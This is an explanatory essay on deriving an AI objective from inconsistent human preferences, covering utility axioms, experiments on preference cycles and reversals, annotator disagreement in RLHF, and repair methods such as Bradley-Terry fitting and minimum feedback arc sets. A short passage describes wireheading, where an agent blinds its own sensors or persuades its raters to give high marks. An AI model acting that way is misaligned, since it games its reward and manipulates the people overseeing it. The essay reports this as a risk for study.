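# Building an AI objective from inconsistent human preferences

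## What does it mean for preferences to be inconsistent, and why does it matter to an AI designer?

An AI system that chooses between actions needs a standard for judging which outcomes are better. In much of AI theory, that standard is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The system predicts the outcomes of each action and chooses the action whose outcomes score highest. Such a rule is hard to write by hand. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book-length design for a safe AI, Hibbard (2015) argued that people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules, and that an AI should learn those values statistically instead.

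Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and their order is never circular. People's preferences are sometimes circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They can also have gaps, where a person can't rank two options, and they can reverse with the hour or the phrasing of a question. Different people's preferences also conflict. A designer who wants to derive a utility function from human preferences therefore has to convert preferences that lack a consistent order into numbers that have one.

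### Preferences and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective judgment that one thing is better than another. A ≽ B means that option A is at least as good as option B for a person or group, and their preference relation is the set of all such statements that hold for them. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, they strictly prefer A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, they are indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, the relation has a gap.

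Preferences are complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. They are transitive if ranking A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, means ranking A at least as high as C. A utility function u represents a preference relation when u(A) ≥ u(B) holds exactly when A ≽ B (A is ranked at least as high as B). Because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, only a complete and transitive relation can have such a function. Hibbard notes that these two properties are also sufficient when the set of outcomes is countable, meaning that the outcomes can be put in a numbered list. At this stage the numbers show only order, so utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 10, 500, 501 for the same three options represent the same preferences.

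A preference cycle is a loop of strict preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It has no utility function, and the proof takes two lines:

u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C).
But C ≻ A requires u(C) > u(A), which is a contradiction.

A cycle also causes practical problems. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging her 10 cents each time. She ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it works only if the collector can trade stamps for money and is always willing to pay something for the next swap, regardless of what has happened so far. A collector who remembers the last round can refuse to trade again, but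 she still has no best stamp. An AI that must pick the best of three actions has the same problem if the preferences it is given form a cycle, because for each action there is another that is preferred to it.

### Adding chance: the four axioms

Actions rarely lead to one certain result. Decision theorists therefore extend preferences from outcomes to lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, identified four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. For any lotteries K, L and M:

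- Completeness: L ≻ M, or M ≻ L, or L ~ M.
- Transitivity: if K ≽ L and L ≽ M, then K ≽ M.
- Continuity: if K ≽ L ≽ M, then some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L. In the words of Demski, an AI alignment researcher, there is a probability that "hits any point between two gambles".
- Independence: L ≻ M exactly when pL + (1−p)K ≻ pM + (1−p)K, for every probability p above zero. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change which side is better.

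The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links these axioms to a utility function. A person's preferences meet all four if and only if there is a function u such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility, that is, by the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If L gives outcome Aᵢ with probability pᵢ, and M gives it with probability qᵢ, then

L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢ u(Aᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(Aᵢ).

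The proof gives a method for finding u. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Any other outcome gets the number p for which the person finds it just as good as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and probability 1 − p of the worst. Suppose someone prefers a week at the sea to a week in the mountains, and prefers both to staying at home. If she finds the mountains for certain just as good as a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the mountains get 0.7. These numbers represent the strength of her preferences as well as their order. But the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so one person's 0.7 can't yet be compared with another's.

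In an example from Hibbard, an AI police officer sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim and can shoot or hold its fire. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard assigns 1.0 if both escape unhurt, 0.8 if only the hitman dies and 0.2 if only the victim dies, with the other outcomes in between or below. Weighting these values by the officer's estimated probabilities gives 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for holding fire, so the officer shoots.

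Of the four axioms, completeness and transitivity matter most when designing a machine that has to act. On Hibbard's analysis, an agent whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive may be unable to choose, while one that violates continuity or independence can still choose, though its choices may shift in odd ways as its probabilities change. He adds that if a designer starts with a utility function over outcomes and extends it to lotteries by taking averages, the resulting preferences automatically satisfy continuity and independence.

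The theorem is limited because it takes probabilities as given. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post about the term's different uses in AI safety, one contributor objected that a real agent has to work out its probabilities for itself. Another replied that a few well-understood chances, such as coin flips, are enough to calibrate the rest. If you value a bet on rain exactly as much as the same bet on a lottery with a 60% chance of winning, you treat rain as 60% likely. The objection is about how an agent forms beliefs, and it doesn't justify cyclic preferences.

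### Six ways to fall short

"Inconsistent preferences" covers several different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

A preference cycle usually comes from comparing options on whatever feature stands out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a visibly nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green one than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue one than box 1. In each pair, the other two colours look equally good to her. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, each for a sensible reason.

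Indifference can also fail to be transitive. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes coffee black clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This failure is mild, and a simple fix is to say that A ≻ B only when u(A) − u(B) exceeds some threshold δ, the smallest difference the person can notice.

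A missing comparison is a pair that the person cannot rank, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. It is easy to mistake for indifference. Hibbard contrasts two candidates for office about whom a voter knows nothing ("don't know") with two whom she has studied and finds equally suitable ("don't care"). Some missing comparisons are resolved once the person learns more or thinks harder, because there was an answer to find. Others could be resolved in several ways, and some never are, because the person has no common basis for comparing the two things. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the person gives one in all of these cases, and the answers look alike in the data.

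Preferences can depend on wording. A shopper may choose a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" but pass over the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". Some psychologists think people construct many of their preferences during elicitation (any procedure for obtaining preferences from people, such as comparisons, ratings or observed choices). If they are right, people sometimes have no preference until one is elicited.

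A person can change his answer without being inconsistent. Suppose a visitor stays when a friend offers tea, but hurries home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He learned something about the friend from the second offer. His choices look like a reversal about tea only if the description of the options leaves out that information.

Preferences can also reverse over time. In a standard example, many people would take one apple today over two apples tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one apple in 50. The usual economic model, which shrinks a good's value by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, rules this pattern out. Under a daily rate r, two apples are worth 2/(1+r) times as much as one apple a day earlier, whether that earlier day is today or day 50. The pattern fits a hyperbolic model, in which value falls as 1/(1 + k × delay). With k = 2, one apple today is worth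 1 and two tomorrow about 0.67, while one apple in 50 days is worth 0.0099 and two in 51 days 0.0194. When day 50 arrives, the same person will prefer the single apple. An AI that buys the apples for this person must decide whether to follow the earlier preference or the later one.

A preference can also conflict with a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Her ranking of cigarettes against no cigarettes may be complete, transitive and steady, so no test of that ranking alone would reveal the conflict.

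Disagreement between people differs from all of these. One friend wants to spend the group's holiday at the beach and another wants the mountains, and neither has made a mistake. Their preferences conflict only because the group must take one holiday, just as a whole population's preferences conflict if one AI is to serve everybody.

### Where an AI's objective comes from

Designers can write a consistent objective by hand, but consistency doesn't guarantee that the objective is good. Hibbard imagines a company whose chief executive tells its AI to maximize profits. This objective is consistent because profit is a single number, but it favours any profitable harmful act whose legal consequences the AI can escape. If the executive adds "but don't harm anyone", the AI needs a rule for whether hard bargaining, lobbying, or a bankruptcy that wipes out the shareholders counts as harm.

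A designer can instead infer the objective from people's choices. Under a simple rule that economists call revealed preference, if someone picked X when Y was available, X counts as at least as good as Y for her. An objective inferred this way includes people's faults as well as their values. The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of an AI assistant that learns from a gambling addict. The addict's preferences contain a cycle that predictably loses him money at the casino, although he otherwise cares about money. The assistant helps to ruin him if it acts on the cycle, but removing the cycle means overruling a choice he made.

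Today's chatbots are trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model, a function that scores an AI's outputs. The developers then adjust the language model, by trial and error, so that its answers earn higher scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one of several components of the later training of modern language models and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

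Any such stand-in creates a risk of wireheading, in which an agent raises its measured reward or utility without achieving what the measure was meant to track. In one form, called self-delusion, the agent alters its own observations, like a cleaning robot that covers its camera so that it sees no dirt. In another, called corrupting the reward generator, the agent alters the people whose judgments define its utility, for instance by persuading them to give high marks.

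### What the conversion loses and adds

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model trained on their judgments gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle. Fitting the model therefore overrides at least one of the judgments, without anyone having decided which.

An AI's objective can be designed to be consistent even when the human preferences it is based on are not. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the hypothesis that a utility function is a useful model of human preferences from the hypothesis that an advanced AI will behave as if it maximized one. A contributor to the discussion argued that the AI should try to be consistent even if people are not, because nothing could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so little is lost by approximating them.

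How much is lost depends on which preferences the approximation discards. A ranking of three options in a cycle has to reverse at least one strict preference or turn some into ties, and nothing in the cycle determines which ones. Another participant in the same discussion described a more everyday problem. He loves his children and likes chocolate, but his wish to have the children around varies far more from moment to moment than his wish for chocolate. A procedure that favored the steadier preference would put chocolate first. He wants an AI to put the children first, but he did not know how to state that as a general rule.

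Converting preferences into a utility function can also add preferences that the person never had. The function must assign numbers to both the pyramids and the panda, even if the person has no ranking of the two. Hibbard accepts this. He argues that societies already make such comparisons when they set budgets for schools and hospitals, and that if people do not give a powerful AI their complete preferences, some non-human process will fill in the rest. That is a good reason to want an answer, but a number supplied by a learning procedure is still not the person's own, and an AI that maximizes the function will treat it the same as the numbers that people meant.

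## How inconsistent are people's preferences when they are measured?

Psychologists and economists have recorded contradictory choices since the 1950s. How much these contradictions matter when building an AI objective depends on how common they are and what causes them.

### Noise, shared bias and settled conflict

Noise is random variation in people's answers that would average out over many repetitions. A shared bias is an error that pushes most people's answers the same way, so averaging does not remove it. A settled conflict is a conflict between values, held by different people or by the same person, that remains when people answer carefully and repeatedly.

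Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If misleading wording cuts each voter's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. Now suppose there is no right answer, and 60 people want one thing while 41 want another. A second vote will produce the same split.

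A designer can reduce noise by asking the same question again. To correct a shared bias, she needs a better question or a model of how the error arises. When settled preferences conflict, somebody has to decide which one gives way or how to compromise, however much data there is.

### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

The classic experiment on cycles is by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell:

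| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize (dollars) | Average winnings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

Amos Tversky offered people five gambles, ordered from a, with the biggest prize, to e, with the best chance of winning. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore such small differences and take the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. Someone following that rule would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

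Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of intransitive preferences and tested the eight who showed them. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of five options 20 times. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet picked e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had majority choices that formed a cycle, and the result was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. Another student described his decision rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When asked whether the rule might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

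These students didn't always choose the same way, so Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if he picked x more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), objected that this definition can make someone's preferences look cyclic when they never are. They imagine a professor who lets a student propose two of three meeting places and always picks the nearer. On Mondays she teaches beside A, and her ranking by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive each day.

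A different test allows for such changes. Write P(x,y) for the share of occasions on which someone picks x over y. On at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1 of the occasions, the person must rank both x over y and y over z. If every ranking is transitive, x also beats z on those occasions, so

P(x,z) ≥ P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1.

The professor passes because she picks A over C 1/3 of the time, exactly the minimum required (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time to pass. A rate of 70% fails, even though there is no majority cycle.

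The student in Tversky's experiment with the most strikingly cyclic choices picked a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, and so should have picked a over e at least 30% of the time. The student did so only 15% of the time, or in 3 choices out of 20 instead of at least 6. With so few trials, chance could explain the shortfall. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, only one of the eight students violated them by a statistically significant amount. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Several participants violated an inequality slightly, but only one did so significantly, in two of the three sets.

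Their conclusion is still disputed. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) criticized the test for assuming that each choice is an independent draw from the person's possible rankings. A student who keeps one ranking for a whole session violates that assumption. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard and Taylor) reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many individuals whose majority choices did cycle in predictable ways, but the professor's case shows why such cycles don't settle the dispute.

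*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used a new kind of evidence, the time people take to answer. People are slower and less consistent when two options seem nearly equal to them, so if random slips cause a cycle, at least one choice in it should be slow. The paper reanalysed two older experiments. In one, participants had majority cycles in about 20 of 95 possible places, and every choice was fast in 54% of those cycles. In the other, they had majority cycles in about 47 of 306 possible places, and every choice was fast in 90% of them.

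A stricter test counts a preference for x over y as real only if, for every possible deadline, x was chosen more often than y among the answers given before it. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60%. All three preferences passed, so this looks like a real cycle. Another participant had a similar cycle, with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but one of the three preferences failed the test.

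How often studies find real cycles in people's preferences depends heavily on the options offered. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) had 220 people judge each problem four times, used the repeats to estimate error rates, and found about 3% violations of transitivity. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) fitted the gambles to each person's tastes to provoke cycles, but found very few. However, *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries designed so that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices.

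Most cycles in ordinary choice data probably come from noise, or from preferences that change between questions. A minority are real, but these look more like a shared bias than a considered value, because they run in a predictable direction. People accept a series of small trade-offs that they reject when they see the total. Tversky's students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, which suggests that they would not have defended a cycle if someone had pointed it out, even though asking them the same questions again would only have confirmed the cycle.

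### Choosing and pricing

Changing the question produces contradictions much more easily. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price they would sell each bet for. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

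People often choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that this inconsistency would disappear when real money was at stake, and tested the idea in 1979. Without incentives, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. With real payoffs, they did so about 70% of the time. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 11% to 13% of cases.

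Random errors would not be so lopsided, so this is a shared bias. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Braga (2003) notes in *Preference Reversal* that either people's preferences are intransitive or procedure invariance fails, which is the principle that equally good methods of asking should reveal the same ranking. If procedure invariance fails, an AI trained on comparisons and one trained on ratings can learn opposite rankings from the same people. Collecting more answers of both kinds would make each ranking more precise but would not make the two rankings agree. The designer has to decide which method to trust or work out how each one distorts the answer.

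### Risk and delay

The Allais pattern, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, breaks the independence axiom. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Tversky gave to 72 people in 1979, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Setting the utility of nothing at zero, the two majority choices require

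u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), so 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500)
and 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

No utility function is consistent with both preferences. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of winning 2,400 removed from each option, and under the independence axiom this should not change which option people prefer.

About 61% of the respondents made both majority choices, so noise is a poor explanation for the pattern. It is harder to say whether the pattern is a bias. Someone who takes the certain 2,400 may be overrating certainty, or may reasonably want to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure gain. If she keeps both choices after seeing the algebra, her values conflict with the axiom. The pattern also seems more robust than cycles, since Baillon and colleagues' subjects produced hardly any cycles but still departed from expected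 utility. That is fairly good news for a designer, because cycles are more disabling for an agent that has to choose.

Reversals over time are common too. In experiments that Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein published in 1995, people chose between a smaller reward and a larger one that came later. As both dates drew closer, 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern, and nearly everyone switched in the same direction, so it isn't noise. If a person later regrets the switch and would have paid to prevent it, treating it as a bias seems fair. But some people stand by both preferences, each at its own time. They have a lasting conflict between an earlier and a later self, and averaging the two sets of answers would implicitly give both selves equal weight.

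### Explaining a choice one did not make

The reasons people give for their choices may not show which preferences they stand by. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. On the rest they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had.

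The researchers called this choice blindness. It reveals a shared bias in self-knowledge, in which people take an outcome to be their own choice and construct reasons to fit it. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that a preference is real. If an AI tells people what they prefer and then asks them to confirm it, they could sincerely agree with its mistakes. The experiment does not show that the original choices were random, because it didn't measure whether people would choose the same face again.

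### The same moral question ten times

Choices about gambles and faces differ from the moral questions that a powerful AI would deal with. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their details reordered to make the repeats hard to spot. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

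When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people repeated their own answer over 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions in the second study, they gave their usual answer between 86% and 88% of the time. Two answers to the same question conflict more often than those figures suggest, because someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will contradict herself in about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of answers (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answers throughout.

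Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and used these weights to score the two patients. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer (a correlation of 0.54 on the controversial questions). This looks like either noise around close calls or indifference, where a person thinks both patients equally deserving but has to pick one. Repeating questions can help in either case, but close calls are also the most informative questions for a system trying to learn where someone's preference switches from one patient to the other.

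Answers to one controversial question about who should get a kidney varied within people as well as between them. One patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The other would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. Across all the answers, 53% favored the first patient. If everyone had flipped a coin, each person's more frequent answer would have made up an average of about 59% of their twenty responses. The actual average was 86%. Most of the split was therefore between people with fairly steady and opposite views, and asking them again would not have resolved their disagreement. The samples were small and mostly American, and the choices were hypothetical, so the percentages may not apply to doctors or patients.

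### What annotator agreement can and can't reveal

Most of the human judgments used in RLHF come from annotators, people paid to compare a model's answers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, reported that its training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That same year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who produced one of its datasets. Two people choosing randomly between two answers would agree half the time.

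The 73% agreement rate between annotators could have two different explanations. Every comparison might have a right answer that each annotator misses 16% of the time through random error. Or annotators might make no mistakes, but on each question 84% of them firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other. In both cases, two randomly chosen annotators would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Collecting several votes per comparison would recover the right answer in the first case but overrule the same minority every time in the second, and the majority answer would look equally clear in both.

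Asking annotators the same question twice would help show whether they disagree because of noise or because their preferences differ, since only noise predicts that they will contradict their own earlier answers. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this kind of self-agreement has received little attention. In 2024, Michael Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in human preference datasets and concluded that most did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. They traced the disagreements to unclear requests, differences of taste in style, and different views on when a model should refuse, as well as to annotation errors.

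### Cycles in model judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. The models' contradictions do not measure human inconsistency, but they end up in the same training data. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026), had models compare ten answers to each question, two at a time. GPT-4o's comparisons contained at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the mathematics problems.

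Even a low error rate can produce those rates, because ten answers make 45 pairs and a single wrong comparison is often enough to create a cycle. If a judge had a fixed ranking of the ten answers and reversed each comparison at random 3% of the time, about two-thirds of the problems would contain a cycle. An error rate of a little over 1% would produce the mathematics figure.

Hu and colleagues treat the cycles as noise and combine several judges to remove them. They prove that this recovers the true ranking if the judges err independently and each gets any given comparison right more than half the time. Judges trained on similar text may well break both conditions, for instance by favouring longer answers. Counting cycles would not reveal this bias, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would have perfectly transitive preferences.

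## How can one person's inconsistent preferences be turned into a single utility function?

No utility function can reproduce a preference cycle, so any utility function derived from cyclic preferences must contradict some of them. Statistical fitting finds the utility scores that best predict a person's choices and attributes the mismatches to chance. Smallest-change methods discard as few of the person's preferences as possible. Hodge decomposition uses the strength of each preference to separate the part that scores can explain from the part that is cyclic.

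### Fitting scores to choices

The usual statistical method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option x a score r(x) and assumes that the chance of someone picking A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. In RLHF, developers usually train a neural network to compute r. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles as one way real human judgments violate the model's assumption.

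The model assumes that a person's preferences are always consistent and that she contradicts herself only because of random errors in reporting them. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) classifies it as a random utility model, in which a person has one true utility for each option and a random error shifts it whenever she makes a comparison.

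The model is fitted by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At those scores, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A cycle therefore doesn't raise any of its options above the others, because each gets one win and one loss. Regenwetter and colleagues' professor, for example, picks meeting place A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Each place wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts that she will choose at random. A larger sample would make the tie look more certain, even though she is not indifferent on any day.

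Bradley-Terry also requires more than transitivity. Suppose someone picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, which are odds of 3 to 1 in each case. Under the model these odds multiply, so they must pick A over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they instead had a transitive ranking each day that varied from day to day, they could pick A over C as little as 50% of the time. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives the general condition that scores can fit the choice probabilities exactly only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

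When that condition fails, the fitted scores can contradict a ranking that contained no cycle. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, and the person usually chooses correctly, but she finds B and C much easier to tell apart than the other pairs. Suppose she picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. With equal numbers of each comparison, B wins more often in total than A (0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, against 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20), so the fitted model ranks B first, even though A beats both others head to head. We can't tell from the choices alone whether her 60% preference for A is weak or just hard for her to see.

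In real data the misfit can be small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on pairs of 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. Measured by squared log odds, 4.2% of the pattern was cyclic, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average. An excess that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so a single set of scores probably didn't generate the votes. But ignoring the cycles lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one. The excess was also less clear when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes came from many people asking many different questions, so we can't tell from them how cyclic any one visitor's preferences were.

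Even a model that predicts choices well can have the wrong utilities. Ge and colleagues studied utilities that are weighted sums of features, such as the price and size of a flat. They proved that the comparisons that happen to be available may not be enough to determine the weights, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, if one flat in every recorded pair is both cheaper and larger, the person's choices don't show how much space she would give up for a lower price. A program could predict her answers to similar pairs, but it could not advise her whether to choose a small, cheap flat or a large, expensive one. Ge and colleagues show that a program can learn the weights efficiently if it can choose its own questions, with or without noise in the answers.

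### Removing the fewest preferences

Another approach keeps as many of the preferences as possible. It represents each option as a point and each preference as an arrow from the better option to the worse. A cycle is a path of arrows that leads back to its start. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, and a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set. After removing it, a program can rank the options by repeatedly giving the next place to one that no arrow from an unranked option points to.

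niplav (2023), a pseudonymous writer, studied two algorithms of this kind in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. The first, EGEDmin, goes through every possible ranking and counts how many arrows it would have to add or remove to turn the person's preferences into that ranking. It returns the rankings with the lowest count. The second, called stepwise, finds every minimum feedback arc set, removes each one in turn from the original diagram, and lists all the rankings that fit the arrows left over.

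The two algorithms always return the same rankings, and a simple count shows why. A full ranking of n options has one arrow per pair, or n(n−1)/2 in all. Suppose the person's preferences have e arrows and a repair removes m of them. The repair keeps e − m arrows, so it has to add n(n−1)/2 − (e − m). The total number of changes is

m + n(n−1)/2 − (e − m) = n(n−1)/2 − e + 2m.

Only m differs between repairs, so the repair with the fewest changes is the one that removes the fewest arrows. For a cycle of three options, the formula gives 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 changes, which are removing one arrow and adding its reverse.

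EGEDmin is slow for more than a few options. It checks about 3.6 million rankings for ten options and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A cleverer search can be faster, but niplav shows that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of options. Designers have to rely on approximations for large sets of options.

There are often several equally small repairs. In a three-option cycle, removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, and each choice puts a different option first. niplav ran EGEDmin on every possible arrow diagram with up to five options and on samples of larger ones. The average number of equally good rankings was 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four, 9.4 for five and about 36 for seven. Only 10% of the five-option diagrams had a single best repair. Most people's preferences are probably more orderly than the average diagram,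 in which half the pairs have either no arrow or arrows in both directions.

In the diagram, two options have no arrow between them if the comparison is missing, and arrows in both directions if the person is indifferent. The repaired ranking has exactly one arrow for each pair, so the algorithm has to add an arrow wherever a comparison is missing and remove one of the two arrows from each tie, treating the tie as a cycle of two options.

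If someone prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, every smallest-change ranking keeps the whole group on top. But these rankings can reverse a clear preference between two options. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to both juice and milk, and both juice and milk to tea, and can't rank juice against milk. Her preferences contain two cycles, and both include her preference for tea over coffee. Removing that one preference breaks both cycles, so every smallest-change ranking puts coffee above tea, even if that was the comparison she was surest of.

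A designer might accept several rankings if each consistent part of the person's preferences were preserved in at least one of them. niplav proves that the number of rankings needed can grow exponentially with the number of options. The proof uses k three-option cycles, stacked so that every option in a higher cycle is preferred to every option in a lower one. Each of the largest consistent parts contains exactly one of the three preferences within each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ such parts. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2ᵏ parts. Preserving them all therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings, which means at least 58 for ten cycles and more than 3,000 for twenty.

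Counting arrows is a choice, and it gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* (2023), an earlier post on the same problem, notes that which repair is right depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences.

### Removing statements instead of arrows

People rarely describe their preferences as a list of pairs. A traveller might say that she prefers morning journeys to evening ones, however she travels, and this statement produces an arrow for several pairs of journeys. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) look for the fewest statements that must be dropped to remove the inconsistency. They mainly aim to combine several people's statements, but the method also works on one person's.

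Their five-statement example is easy to recast as a choice of journeys. A traveller says:

1. Morning is better than evening, however I travel.
2. By train, morning is better than evening.
3. In the evening, the train is better than the plane.
4. The plane is better than the train.
5. Evening is better than morning.

The smallest repair is to drop two statements. One is statement 5, because keeping it would mean dropping both 1 and 2. The other is either 3 or 4, because they conflict about evening journeys. Both choices drop the same number of statements, but dropping 3 is the smaller change if we count arrows, because 3 covers only evenings and 4 covers the whole day.

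Removing a minimum feedback arc set can produce a ranking that does not match any subset of her statements. For example, the ranking might place the plane above the train in the morning but not in the evening, although statement 4 covers both. She could not then say which of her statements the program had accepted.

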